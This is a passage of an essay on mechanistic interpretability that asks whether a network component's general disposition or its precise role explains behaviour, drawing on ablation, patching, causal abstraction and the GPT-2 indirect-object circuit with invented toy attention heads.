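# General dispositions and precise roles of components in explanations of neural network behaviour

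## Ways of saying what a component does

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by describing its inner workings. A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. An automatic training process adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs are good enough, so developers can have a working system without knowing how it works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy as reverse engineering, in which researchers split the network into parts, propose a description of what each part does, and test that description.

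Researchers often describe a component, meaning any part of a network that they can study and alter separately, by what it does in general. For example, they might say that one component copies names and another detects repeated words. They want to explain some piece of behaviour, such as the network's choice of "Mary" as the next word of a sentence. This raises the philosophical problem of whether a statement about what a component generally does can explain that choice, or whether the explanation must state exactly what the component did.

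### How information moves through a transformer

Nearly all recent language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the results to them. Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and carries the results of each layer to later ones.

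In each layer, attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and feed-forward networks work on each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities.

Because everything enters the stream by addition, the final scores are sums too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out this sum in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. If we ignore a rescaling step before the final matrix, the score of "Mary" is the sum of contributions from each head, each feed-forward network and the original token vector. The part of the score that comes directly from one component is that component's direct logit attribution.

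Attention heads need a closer look, since most of the disputed descriptions are descriptions of heads. Two separate sets of weights fix what a head does. The query-key weights determine how much attention the head gives, from the current position, to that position and each earlier one. These amounts are positive and add up to one. The output-value weights determine what the head adds to the stream for each position it attends to. The output of a head at position i is

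Σ_j a(i, j) · x(j) · W_OV

where x(j) is the residual stream at position j, a(i, j) is the attention from i to j, W_OV is the output-value matrix, and the sum runs over all positions j up to i. As Elhage and colleagues emphasise, where a head gets its information is completely separable from what it then does with it. (Researchers say that a head "reads", "writes" and "attends". These words are shorthand for the multiplications above.)

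### A toy head

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model with twelve layers of twelve heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A human reader will say "Mary". This task, called indirect object identification, is still a common test case. For example, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes an audit of the same model on the same task.

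Here is a toy head for that sentence, with invented numbers. At the final position, it puts 0.7 of its attention on "Mary", 0.2 on "John" (both occurrences together) and 0.1 on words that don't affect either name's score. Full attention to a name would add 5 to its score, so the head adds 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 to the score of "Mary" and 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the score of "John", a margin of 2.5. If the rest of the network added equally to both scores, "Mary" would be about twelve times as probable as "John", because the softmax raises e to the power of each score and e^2.5 ≈ 12.

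Attention alone does not establish a head's effect on the output, so an attention pattern that makes sense to a human may not correspond to what the network uses. The head puts 0.7 of its attention on "Mary" and the model outputs "Mary", but a head with the same attention pattern and different output-value weights might leave both scores unchanged. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that early experimenters could remove some high-attention heads with negligible effect, while some heads that looked minor proved critical.

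### Changing a component to see what happens

So researchers intervene. In the simplest intervention, ablation, they remove a component's output, or replace it with an uninformative value, and see what changes. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare ablation to the study of brain lesions. Setting the toy head's output to zero removes its margin of 2.5, and the two names become equally likely if nothing else in the network favours "Mary".

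Zero is a rather arbitrary replacement, though. Wang and colleagues point out that later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant, in which case deleting it disrupts more than the experimenter intended. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference texts. Their reference texts used the same sentence templates with three unrelated random names, so the average keeps the information that the head is writing a name but removes which name it is. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) states the general point that mean ablation deletes the information that varies across the reference texts and keeps what is constant. What an ablation tests therefore depends on those texts.

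Patching replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another. In the standard method, as Millière and Buckner describe it, an experimenter runs the network on "The capital of France is" and stores its internal values. The experimenter then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", where it answers "Berlin", and runs that sentence again with one component's value swapped for the stored one. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that component carries information that affects the answer. The toy head can be patched with its output on "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". On that sentence its attention goes mostly to "John", so it adds 3.5 to "John" and 1 to "Mary". Patching this output into the original sentence changes a margin of 2.5 for "Mary" into a margin of 2.5 for "John".

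According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), patching between two such sentences tends to keep a network closer to its normal range of operation than zero or mean ablation does. However, as Sharkey and colleagues observe, it leaves out whatever the two runs share. Swapping France for Italy shows which components matter for the difference between "Paris" and "Rome", but not which ones matter for the answer being a city.

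Most causal claims in the field rest on interventions of this kind. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, ranks them as the gold standard for finding the components behind a behaviour, though they require a lot of computation. Millière and Buckner link them to interventionism, a philosophical account of causation on which X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y (or the probabilities of its values) while everything else stays fixed. In a network, it is hard to keep everything else fixed. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads that normally copy the name in GPT-2 small, other heads, which they called Backup Name Mover Heads, began to copy it. A small drop in performance after an ablation therefore does not prove that the ablated component had no role in the behaviour.

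### Three descriptions of one head

We can describe the toy head by its general tendency, which is to copy what it attends to. We call this a "dispositional attribution", a statement of what a component tends to do over a range of inputs. We can also describe the head by its role, meaning what it contributes to a particular task, which here is supplying the indirect object. Or we can give its exact input-output function, which lists what it adds to every token's score for every input it could receive.

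These descriptions lead to different predictions when the circumstances change. Suppose an earlier head in the toy network steers attention away from whichever name occurs twice. A researcher might ablate that head, or the network might receive a sentence in which nobody gives anything to anyone.

| Situation | Attention on Mary / John | Added to Mary / John | Copies what it attends to? | Supplies the indirect object? |
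|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original sentence | 0.7 / 0.2 | 3.5 / 1 | Yes | Yes |
| The same, with the earlier head ablated | 0.45 / 0.45 | 2.25 / 2.25 | Yes | No |
| "Mary chaired the meeting, and afterwards everyone thanked" | 0.8 / no John | 4 / no John | Yes | No, there is none |

The head's weights are the same in all three rows. Its operation, which is what it does to its own inputs, described without reference to any task, is also the same in all three, but the head has the role in only some of them.

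The earlier head is modelled on real ones. Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small performs the task by describing a circuit (a set of components and the connections between them) of 26 attention heads. Some of the heads detect that a name has occurred before. Others, the S-Inhibition Heads ("S" for the repeated subject), use that signal to turn attention away from the repeated name. The Name Mover Heads then copy the remaining name. Across the test sentences, the Name Mover Heads gave the indirect object an average attention of 0.59, and the more attention a name got, the more the heads' output favoured it (correlation above 0.81).

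Real models also contain heads that perform the operation but don't play the role. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) worked out what heads do from their weights, without running the model. They multiplied each head's output-value matrix by the matrices that convert tokens into vectors and vectors into scores. This gives a number for how strongly the head would promote each token when attending to any given token. The method identified the name-copying heads that Wang and colleagues had found, along with 25 other heads in GPT-2 small that perform similar operations and that earlier analyses had not reported. These may take no part in the indirect-object circuit, though they may serve some related task that nobody has examined.

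An exact input-output function can be very large. For a one-layer model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, Elhage and colleagues estimate that the table of what a single head writes has about 2.5 billion entries, and describing where the head attends requires a separate table. The toy head's table might have some odd entries. Perhaps full attention to "Mary" also adds 0.3 to "Marie", and full attention to "Will", which is a verb as well as a name, adds only 1 to "Will" where other names get 5. "Copies what it attends to" would still be a fair general description of the head, but an exact description has to include these oddities. An exact description may also be useless. Millière and Buckner argue that a complete mathematical description of a whole language model would not by itself explain the model's behaviour in any specific context.

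A precise attribution can state exactly what a component computes, which takes the giant table, or exactly what it contributes to a given behaviour. People who ask for precision usually want something smaller than the table, and the second kind of statement is short. For the original sentence, the toy head contributes 3.5 for "Mary" and 1 for "John", a margin of 2.5. This statement describes the head's role, and it would have been false if the earlier head had been ablated.

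It is unclear how general a general description of a component has to be. Elhage and colleagues found copying hard to define when they tried to detect copying heads automatically, because some heads in slightly larger models "copy" a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words and never quite copy a word. By the measure they settled for, a head can count as copying on average and still lower the score of some tokens it attends to. Thresholds also vary, so two researchers who report that a head copies names may be making rather different claims. Wang and colleagues gave each head a copy score, the proportion of names that are among the five highest-scoring tokens when the head attends fully to them. The three Name Mover Heads all scored above 95 per cent, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. Elhelo and Geva used a stricter test for each name, which in the GPT-2 models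 had to be the highest-scoring token, but a far looser one for the head, which had to pass on only 15 per cent of names.

More than one general description can be true of the same component. Elhelo and Geva found that all the known name-copying heads also perform other operations. This makes them polysemantic, the usual word for a component that does several apparently unrelated things.

### The general description as a disposition

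Philosophers have a word for properties like copying what one attends to. A disposition is a property of tending to do something under certain conditions. A glass is fragile, and this is true of it in the cupboard, where nothing is happening to it. What makes it true? The simplest proposal is a conditional, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Dispositions* (2006), states as follows:

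An object is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M if it were the case that C.

Here C is the stimulus and M is the manifestation. For fragility, the stimulus is being struck and the manifestation is breaking, so a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if someone struck it. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. O. Quine endorsed this simple conditional analysis. Later philosophers produced counterexamples, such as a fragile glass that would survive a blow because it is wrapped in packing material, and proposed more elaborate conditionals. The simple version is enough to state the question about networks.

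For the toy head, the stimulus is the head's attending to a name, and the manifestation is a rise in that name's score. On this analysis, the head is disposed to copy names if and only if, were it to attend to a name, that name's score would rise. The disposition's causal basis is the property that produces the manifestation. For the glass this is its molecular structure, and for the head it is its weights. Like the glass in the cupboard, the head keeps its disposition to copy names when it isn't copying any, for example on a text without names.

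Wang and colleagues' copy score can serve as a test for a disposition, though they did not present it as one. They took the residual stream at the position of a name, multiplied it by the head's output-value matrix as though the head were attending only to that name, and looked at which tokens ranked highest. This calculation makes the antecedent of the conditional true for a thousand samples. The score also shows that the disposition comes in degrees, as fragility does.

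The disposition we attribute to a component depends on which stimulus we choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes conventional dispositions such as fragility, whose names do not mention a stimulus or a manifestation, from canonical ones, whose names state both, such as the disposition to break in response to being struck. "Name mover" is a conventional name that can be spelled out in more than one way. If the stimulus is attending to a name, the conditional depends on the head's own output-value weights and on how the rest of the network turns its output into scores. If the stimulus is instead the arrival of a sentence with two names, one of them repeated, and the manifestation is a higher score for the other name, then "supplies the indirect object" also looks like a disposition. But that conditional holds only as long as other heads direct the attention correctly, so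 a researcher can make it false without changing the head itself.

### One output or many

Someone may ask why the network wrote "Mary" at the end of a particular sentence, or why it picks the right name in sentence after sentence. Sharkey and colleagues associate these two questions with different strands of interpretability research. Researchers in an older strand asked why a model made a particular decision, while those working on what is now called mechanistic interpretability ask how a model solves a general class of problems. Ferrando and colleagues note that an account of a single prediction is usually called a local explanation.

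Explaining the toy head's single output requires particular figures: 0.7 of the attention, a contribution of 3.5 to the score, and a margin of 2.5 over "John". These figures will all be different for the next sentence. Wang and colleagues found a pattern across 100,000 test sentences, in which GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3 per cent of the time, by 3.56 on average. An explanation of this pattern has to mention something that many sentences have in common, and a list of 100,000 margins, however exact, does not obviously do so.

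How successes are counted also affects what needs explaining. The audit in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* put the same model's accuracy at 79.7 per cent. The figures need not conflict, because a model can score "Mary" above "John" and still score a third word, such as "the", above both. A head that copies names might explain the choice between the names very well but not the third word's higher score.

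The question is whether a general description of a component can be part of a causal explanation of what a network does, or whether only the component's precise role can. One answer is that only the precise role explains, because what the head actually contributed caused "Mary", and the general tendency is at best a useful summary of many such contributions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) were not addressing this question, but their definition in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* fits this answer, since it says that a causal-mechanistic explanation covers the whole process from end to end. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper, describes this as a continuous chain of causal steps, as opposed to a correlation or a general law. Causal abstraction, which tries to match a network's computations step by step with a simpler model, also fits this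 answer. A second answer is that a disposition can explain, as the fragility of a glass seems to explain why it broke, and may be just what is needed to explain a pattern. A third answer is that a component has no function to report until someone specifies the circuit, the task and the inputs, so "copies names" is incomplete and becomes explanatory, if it ever does, only once that context is filled in.

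## The view that only a component's precise role explains

The toy head copies whatever it attends to, whether or not an earlier head has turned its attention away from "John". When a researcher ablates that earlier head, the network loses its preference for "Mary". The toy head still has the same tendency to copy, but its contribution falls from a margin of 2.5 for "Mary" to no margin. If whatever explains a difference between two cases must itself differ between them, then the toy head's contribution, rather than its tendency to copy, explains why the preference disappeared.

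This is the simplest argument for the view that only a component's precise role explains. Its supporters can accept that "copies names" is true of the head and helps researchers decide where to look. They deny only that the description belongs in the finished explanation. Several works on interpretability set standards that favour this view, although they are not about dispositions.

### Explanation without gaps

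In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a causal-mechanistic explanation to go step by step from cause to effect "without any unexplained gaps". They distinguish this from a "telic" explanation, which explains a thing by its purpose or function, as when we say the heart is for pumping blood. They exclude other kinds of explanation from mechanistic interpretability, though they don't consider them useless.

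Whether "copies names" passes depends on what the speaker means. If "name mover" states what the head is for, it is telic, like the statement about the heart. More often, researchers mean that when the head attends to a name, it raises that name's score. This claim is causal, but it leaves out why the head attended to "Mary" rather than "John" and what the later layers did with the result.

Wang and colleagues had judged explanations by whether they produce the same outputs as the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this behavioural faithfulness, and also ask for a stronger property, explanatory faithfulness, which concerns the explanation's steps. An explanation has this property, over a given range of inputs, to the extent that the value s(i) it gives for each layer i is close to the model's activations x(i) at that layer. For example, the rule "write the name that occurs only once" predicts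 which name GPT-2 small prefers in nearly all of Wang and colleagues' test sentences, so its behavioural faithfulness on that task is high. But the rule gives no intermediate values to compare with the model's activations.

An explanation that passes this test has to be detailed enough to run, like a sketch of a computer program, and each of its stages has to correspond to some place in the model. Nobody could run "copies names", because it doesn't specify which name to copy or how much to raise its score. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also think that a good explanation matches the "ur-explanation", the ideal account of the model's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They argue that there is only one such account.

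Some researchers accept explanations that cover only part of the chain. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace how researchers have used the word "mechanistic" and describe a narrow technical definition, which covers research that finds the causal mechanisms behind all or part of the change from input to output. Their example is a model that uses induction heads to continue "ABABA" with "B". Some of these attention heads search for an earlier "A", and others attend to the token that came after it. This explanation meets the narrow definition, although it covers only part of the path from input to output.

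Some researchers have recently proposed an even narrower definition of "mechanistic", which requires a complete causal path from the input to the output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that induction heads alone would not meet this requirement, because a researcher would also have to explain how the model identifies "ABABA" as a repeating pattern of two tokens, and how it gets from attending to the earlier occurrences to predicting "B". They add that the definition excludes most early work in mechanistic interpretability and that few researchers have adopted it. The requirement is therefore a proposal about what explanations should be, and the field's ordinary use of "mechanistic" gives it little support.

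Completeness is also easily confused with precision. An explanation can cover every step from input to output and still describe each one vaguely. Wang and colleagues' circuit for "Mary" covers most of the path, but they describe each step in general terms, such as copying the remaining name. A precise account of a single head can also leave out everything before and after it. The view that only precise roles explain therefore needs both Ayonrinde and Jaburi's matching requirement and their ban on gaps.

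### What a graph of influences leaves out

A common way to describe how a network's components interact is to draw a graph. Each node is a part of the network that was active on some input, and each edge shows how strongly one part influenced another. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) drew such graphs for a small language model with 67 million parameters, after splitting its weights into simpler pieces. They argued that these graphs, including their own, do not fully explain the model. Nobody can compute the model's output from the graph alone, because an edge gives the strength of an influence but not the function that connects the two nodes.

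Suppose two nodes, x and y, feed into a third, and both have the value 1 on some input. The third node might compute x · y or x + y − 1. In both cases its value is 1, and a tiny increase in x or y raises it by the same amount. If we measure influence by tiny changes, as researchers commonly do, the two networks have identical graphs. But on another input, where x and y are both 2, the first network gives 4 and the second gives 3.

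The estimated strengths can also be wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues mention attention heads whose softmax has saturated, meaning that nearly all the attention already goes to one place. For example, a head might divide its attention equally between two positions until an earlier component adds 10 to the score of one of them. That position then gets about 99.995 per cent of the attention, and small changes in its score make almost no difference. The usual calculation multiplies this very low rate of change by 10, so it puts the earlier component's influence at about 0.05 percentage points. Removing the component would actually lower the position's share of attention by about 50 percentage points, roughly a thousand times the estimate.

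Bushnaq and colleagues find these graphs useful as a basic picture of how information flows, but they think a full explanation would be an end-to-end algorithm essentially equivalent to the network's own. This view supports the demand for precision, because a statement like "the earlier head influences the toy head" isn't enough.

The same argument counts against exact figures from a single run, such as the toy head's 3.5 for "Mary" and 1 for "John", and collecting more of them doesn't necessarily help. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine someone who invents a separate component for every training example and tunes each one until it reproduces the model's output on that example. The result would match the model perfectly on all the training data, but it would be a giant lookup table, with no connection to how the model works and no predictions for new inputs. So if precise roles are to explain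 behaviour, a precise description has to state correctly how a component's output depends on its input and how later components depend on that output, rather than just list exact figures.

### How causal abstraction tests a precise claim

Causal abstraction is the most developed method for testing statements about a component's precise role. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) ask when a simple, understandable algorithm counts as a faithful interpretation of a complicated network.

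In the worked example, a network receives four shapes, in two pairs, and has to output True if both pairs match or if neither does. For the input pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, the right output is False, because only the first pair matches.

The researcher starts with a high-level model, an algorithm the network may be using. Here the model has two intermediate variables. Y1 is True if the first pair matches, and Y2 is True if the second pair matches. The output is True if Y1 and Y2 have the same value.

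The next step is a mapping, which Geiger and colleagues call an alignment. It assigns a group of neurons to each variable and translates the group's activations into the variable's values. In their network, four neurons in the first hidden layer stand for Y1 and the other four stand for Y2. To find the translation, the researcher runs the network and the algorithm on the same inputs and labels each pattern of activations with the value the algorithm gives the variable. If one pattern would need two different labels, and the algorithm's answer depends on which label is used, the algorithm does not fit the network under that mapping.

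Then the researcher performs interchange interventions, which are a form of patching. Each one uses a "base" input and a "source" input. Suppose the base is the input above, and the source is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. The researcher runs the network on the base, but replaces the activations of the four neurons for Y2 with their activations on the source. The researcher makes the same change in the algorithm. Y1 keeps its base value, True, and Y2 takes its source value, also True, so the algorithm's output changes from False to True. If the neurons do the job of Y2, the network's output should change to True as well.

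The researcher repeats this for many pairs of inputs and counts the successes. The interchange intervention accuracy over n swaps is

accuracy = (1/n) · Σ_k 1[T(N_k) = H_k]

where N_k is the network's output after swap k, T translates it into the algorithm's terms, H_k is the algorithm's output after the same swap, and 1[…] is 1 when the two agree and 0 otherwise. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing, and the formula measures only whether the network and the algorithm give the same answers.

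With three shapes in four places, there are 81 possible inputs, and so 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source. Geiger and colleagues set the weights by hand so that the network would follow the algorithm, and they report that its output matched the algorithm's prediction after every swap. When they instead trained a network on the same task, they could not tell from its weights whether it used this algorithm, but they found a rotation of its hidden activations under which the algorithm did fit.

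Geiger and colleagues contrast this method with ablation, which can show that a network uses a concept but not how. The difference matters here because most general descriptions of components are supported by attention patterns and ablations.

### Two hypotheses behind "copies the name"

A swap can separate hypotheses that a general description lumps together. In an invented example that uses the procedure just described, a network performs the "Mary" task, and a head some way before the end of the network attends to "Mary". Ablating the head ruins the answer, and researchers report that it "copies the name". The head's output affects the answer only through later components, so there are at least two possibilities for what it passes on to them.

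It might pass on the name's identity. The high-level model would then be:

V = the name that occurs once; answer = V

Or it might pass on the name's position, and later components might look up the name in that place:

V = the place, first or second, of the name that occurs once; answer = the name in place V of the current sentence

Both algorithms give the right answer to every ordinary sentence of this type, so normal testing can't distinguish them. Ablation can't either, because losing either the identity or the position would ruin the answer. Some interchange interventions can distinguish them. In the table below, the base sentence is always "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the researcher replaces the head's output on it with the head's output on the source sentence.

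| Source sentence | Prediction if the head carries identity | Prediction if the head carries position |
|---|---|---|
| "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" | John | John |
| "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Mary | John |
| "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to" | Anna | Mary |

In the second row, the source sentence has "Mary" in second place. If the head carries identity, it still passes on "Mary" and the answer stays the same. If it carries position, it passes on "second place" and the answer becomes "John", the second name in the base sentence.

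The experiment in the first row is a natural one to run, but it doesn't separate the hypotheses. A researcher who ran only swaps of that kind would find both hypotheses 100 per cent accurate. Suppose the head in fact carries identity, and the researcher runs a hundred swaps of each of the three kinds. The identity hypothesis gets all 300 right, while the position hypothesis gets only the first hundred right, an accuracy of one third. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless we know which swaps were used. A head might also pass on some of both identity and position, in which case neither hypothesis would score perfectly.

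This is probably the best argument for demanding precision. "Copies the name" doesn't lead to a definite prediction for the second row, because it describes a head that works in either way. It therefore doesn't yet explain how the head helps to produce "Mary".

But the identity hypothesis is also a general description. It covers every sentence of this type, and the swaps tested it on hundreds of them. We could state it as the head's disposition to pass on whichever name it attends to. The table is strong evidence against vague descriptions of components, but general descriptions don't have to be vague.

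A related test, causal scrubbing, checks a hypothesis by replacing everything that it implies should not matter. Lawrence Chan and others proposed it in 2022, and Geiger and colleagues describe how it works. The researcher picks an input and a hypothesis about which parts of the network compute which variables. Connections outside the supposed circuit receive values from randomly chosen inputs. Connections inside it receive values only from other inputs that give the relevant variable the same value as the original input does. The researcher then measures how much of the network's performance remains.

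To test the identity hypothesis, the researcher would replace the head's output with its output on any other sentence whose answer is "Mary". If the head actually carried position, many of these replacements would come from sentences where "Mary" is the second name, so the network would start to write "John" and the researcher would correctly reject the hypothesis.

Causal scrubbing has a weakness, though, because of how it chooses replacements. Suppose a cautious researcher claims that the head carries both the identity and the position. The replacements must then agree with the original on both, so the network still performs well whichever one the head really carries. A more detailed hypothesis is therefore tested against fewer replacements. Geiger and colleagues note that the procedure never changes a variable in the high-level model to see whether the network changes accordingly. An interchange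 intervention does this, and to predict its result the researcher would have to specify what later components do when the identity and the position point to different names.

### How precise an explanation has to be

No explanation that people can use is completely precise, as the writers who ask for precision acknowledge. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a remark by Dmitry Vaintrob that we can only ever interpret a neural network "at a given scale of precision". They agree and add that we also have to choose a metric, because it isn't always clear what counts as more precise. In their view, the right scale depends on what the explanation is for. Guaranteeing that a critical system is safe requires a very exact account, while a rougher one may be enough for monitoring or steering a model. A maximally precise explanation would include a lot of noise along with what matters.

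How much we need to know about the toy head depends on the metric. We can predict which of two names gets the higher probability just by knowing that the head copies what it attends to and attends mostly to "Mary". But to predict the probability of "Mary" to within one per cent, we need the exact contributions of this head and of everything else in the network.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, turn this idea into a formal condition. They point out that describing a component as "a mathematical function" is perfectly correct and tells us nothing. To exclude such descriptions, they require that someone who has only the description should be able to reconstruct what the component does, with an error no greater than some chosen tolerance:

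d(f, f*) ≤ ε

Here f is the component's actual function, f* is the function reconstructed from the description, d measures the distance between them, and ε is the tolerance. The measure can cover all inputs or only those that matter for some task.

We can apply this test to the toy head's output. "Copies names" fails because we can't reconstruct any numbers from it. We can reconstruct a table from "Adds 5 to the score of any name it fully attends to, and nothing to other tokens". Suppose the head's only oddities are the two already imagined: full attention to "Mary" also adds 0.3 to "Marie", and full attention to "Will" adds only 1 to "Will". If d is the largest error in the table, then d is 4, because of "Will", and the description fails with a tolerance of 0.5. If we add "except 'Will', which gets 1", the largest error is the 0.3 for "Marie", so the description passes. The amended description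 is a single sentence that stands in for a table with billions of entries, and it still recognisably describes what the head generally does.

Bushnaq and colleagues accept a similar compromise. In a theoretical case they discuss, supposedly inactive parts of a network affect the output very slightly, and matter only if someone ablates a very particular set of components on a very particular input. They call a description that leaves those parts out "mostly" faithful, and think it is usually worth accepting because it is much shorter and still predicts almost every case of interest.

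These concessions weaken the view considerably. In its strong form, the view is that a general description of a component can never be part of a causal explanation. Gauderis and colleagues require the description to be specific enough to reconstruct the component's behaviour within some tolerance, and a general description can meet that condition. (Some philosophers go further and hold that needless detail makes a causal explanation worse, an idea known as proportionality.) But the argument about ablating the earlier head still stands. No matter how accurately we describe what the toy head does with its input, we can't explain why the preference for "Mary" disappeared unless we also say what the head was attending to.

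### When several explanations pass

Another objection is that the tests may not pick out one precise role. Gauderis and colleagues cite a result by Denis Sutter and others, according to which any high-level model can fit any network if there are no limits on how the mapping between them translates activations into variables. This is partly because the activations near the start of a network contain the whole sentence in some form. A complex enough translation could compute from them which name occurs only once, and a careless researcher might conclude that the network had already found the answer, when in fact the translation had computed it.

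Researchers can restrict the mapping, for instance by allowing only linear translations. But then the claim that a component plays a certain role depends on an assumption about how networks store information, and the swaps don't test that assumption.

Even strict tests can leave many candidate explanations. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data fix its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, applied this idea to mechanistic interpretability, asking whether its usual tests fix a unique explanation. They counted two explanations of the same behaviour by the same strategy as incompatible if they used different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

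Méloux and colleagues used tiny networks so that they could check every possibility. In the main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each learned XOR, the function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They counted 56 ways to compute XOR with formulas up to three steps deep. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse.

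They then looked for explanations in two ways. First, they listed every part of the network that could compute XOR perfectly without the rest, and looked for ways to read each part's neurons as logical steps. They found 85 such circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, which gives more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons. Second, they started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where interchange interventions would support them. They found 159 mappings with 100 per cent accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

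| | Smallest networks (2 neurons per hidden layer) | Largest networks (5 neurons per hidden layer) |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of explanations, starting from circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Median number of explanations, starting from algorithms | 8 | 3,700 |

The number of valid explanations grew quickly with the size of the network, as the table shows for networks trained on a single logical function. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had only one circuit with only one reading. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

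Both findings have limits as evidence against precise roles. The 45,000 readings are weaker evidence than the 159 mappings, because a reading only had to fit the activations layer by layer, whereas the mappings had to survive swaps. But ignoring the small random noise that the researchers added, XOR has only four possible inputs and so only sixteen ways to pair a base with a source. It is not very surprising that different algorithms agree on so few cases. Similarly, the identity and position hypotheses about the copying head looked equally good until the researcher chose more informative swaps.

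Some of the results suggest that richer tasks reduce the number of possible explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations per function fell significantly as functions were added, up to four. Language models learn an enormous number of tasks, which might reduce the number further, but they are also vastly larger, and in the experiments larger networks had more explanations. The researchers also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers. They couldn't search the rest of the network, and they acknowledge that their toy networks differ drastically from large language models. Still, they think anyone who claims that the problem goes away at scale has to show why.

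Méloux and colleagues are not sure that uniqueness matters. A researcher who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so. They also point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but yield the same predictions. Someone who thinks that only a component's precise role explains cannot easily accept this answer, because it gives up the claim that there is one role to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's ur-explanation may still exist and be unique, but if so, these tests do not always find it.

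A precise attribution can state what a neuron computes or what it contributes to the task, and these experiments leave only the second uncertain. Anyone can calculate a neuron's output for any input from its weights. But the tests don't establish whether, for example, the neuron supplies "at least one input is 1" to one algorithm or does a different job in another. A defender of the view can therefore rely on exact input-output functions, which are unique but enormous and don't by themselves explain any particular behaviour. Or the defender can keep to roles, which are short enough to understand, and accept that they may be no better established than the general descriptions they were meant to replace.

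## The view that a general disposition can explain

People often explain events by dispositions, saying that a man ran away because he was a coward or that a vase broke because it was fragile. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, adds scientific examples such as conductivity and volatility. She observes that these look like causal explanations, because we seem to learn from them something about how the event came about. On the dispositional view, researchers can explain a network's behaviour in the same way. For example, the toy network wrote "Mary" because one of its heads copies what it attends to, and in that sentence that head attended mostly to "Mary".

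This explanation combines a disposition with its stimulus, as when we say that a vase was fragile and somebody knocked it over. It can therefore account for the ablation result, because ablating the earlier head changed the stimulus by making the toy head attend equally to both names. The toy head's disposition can help explain its behaviour even if the ablation left that disposition unchanged, just as a vase's fragility helps explain why it broke even though it was equally fragile before the blow.

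A more serious objection, which applies to dispositions of every kind, is that whatever underlies the disposition, such as the molecular structure of the glass, fully causes the effect, so the disposition itself causes nothing. The philosophers who debated this objection were not writing about neural networks, so the examples with heads below apply their arguments to a new case. Networks suit this purpose well because we can print out every weight of a head, whereas we seldom know the basis of a vase's fragility in detail.

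### Two heads that copy

To keep the number of weights small, suppose the toy network has a vocabulary of only three names and represents each as a list of three numbers. "Mary" is (1, 0, 0), "John" is (0, 1, 0) and "Anna" is (0, 0, 1). Suppose also that the final matrix takes each name's score directly from that name's place in the list. A head's output-value weights are then a grid of nine numbers, and each row shows what the head adds to the three scores when it puts all its attention on one name.

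| Full attention to | Head A adds to Mary / John / Anna | Head B adds to Mary / John / Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | 5 / 0 / 0 | 4 / −1 / −1 |
| John | 0 / 5 / 0 | −1 / 4 / −1 |
| Anna | 0 / 0 / 5 | −1 / −1 / 4 |

Head A is the familiar toy head. Head B has different weights, and when it attends to one name it also lowers the scores of the others. In the original sentence, with 0.7 of the attention on "Mary" and 0.2 on "John", Head A adds 3.5 to "Mary" and 1 to "John". Head B would add 0.7 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 to "Mary" and 0.2 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.1 to "John". The margin is 2.5 either way. For both heads, the margin between any two names is

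margin = k · (a₁ − a₂)

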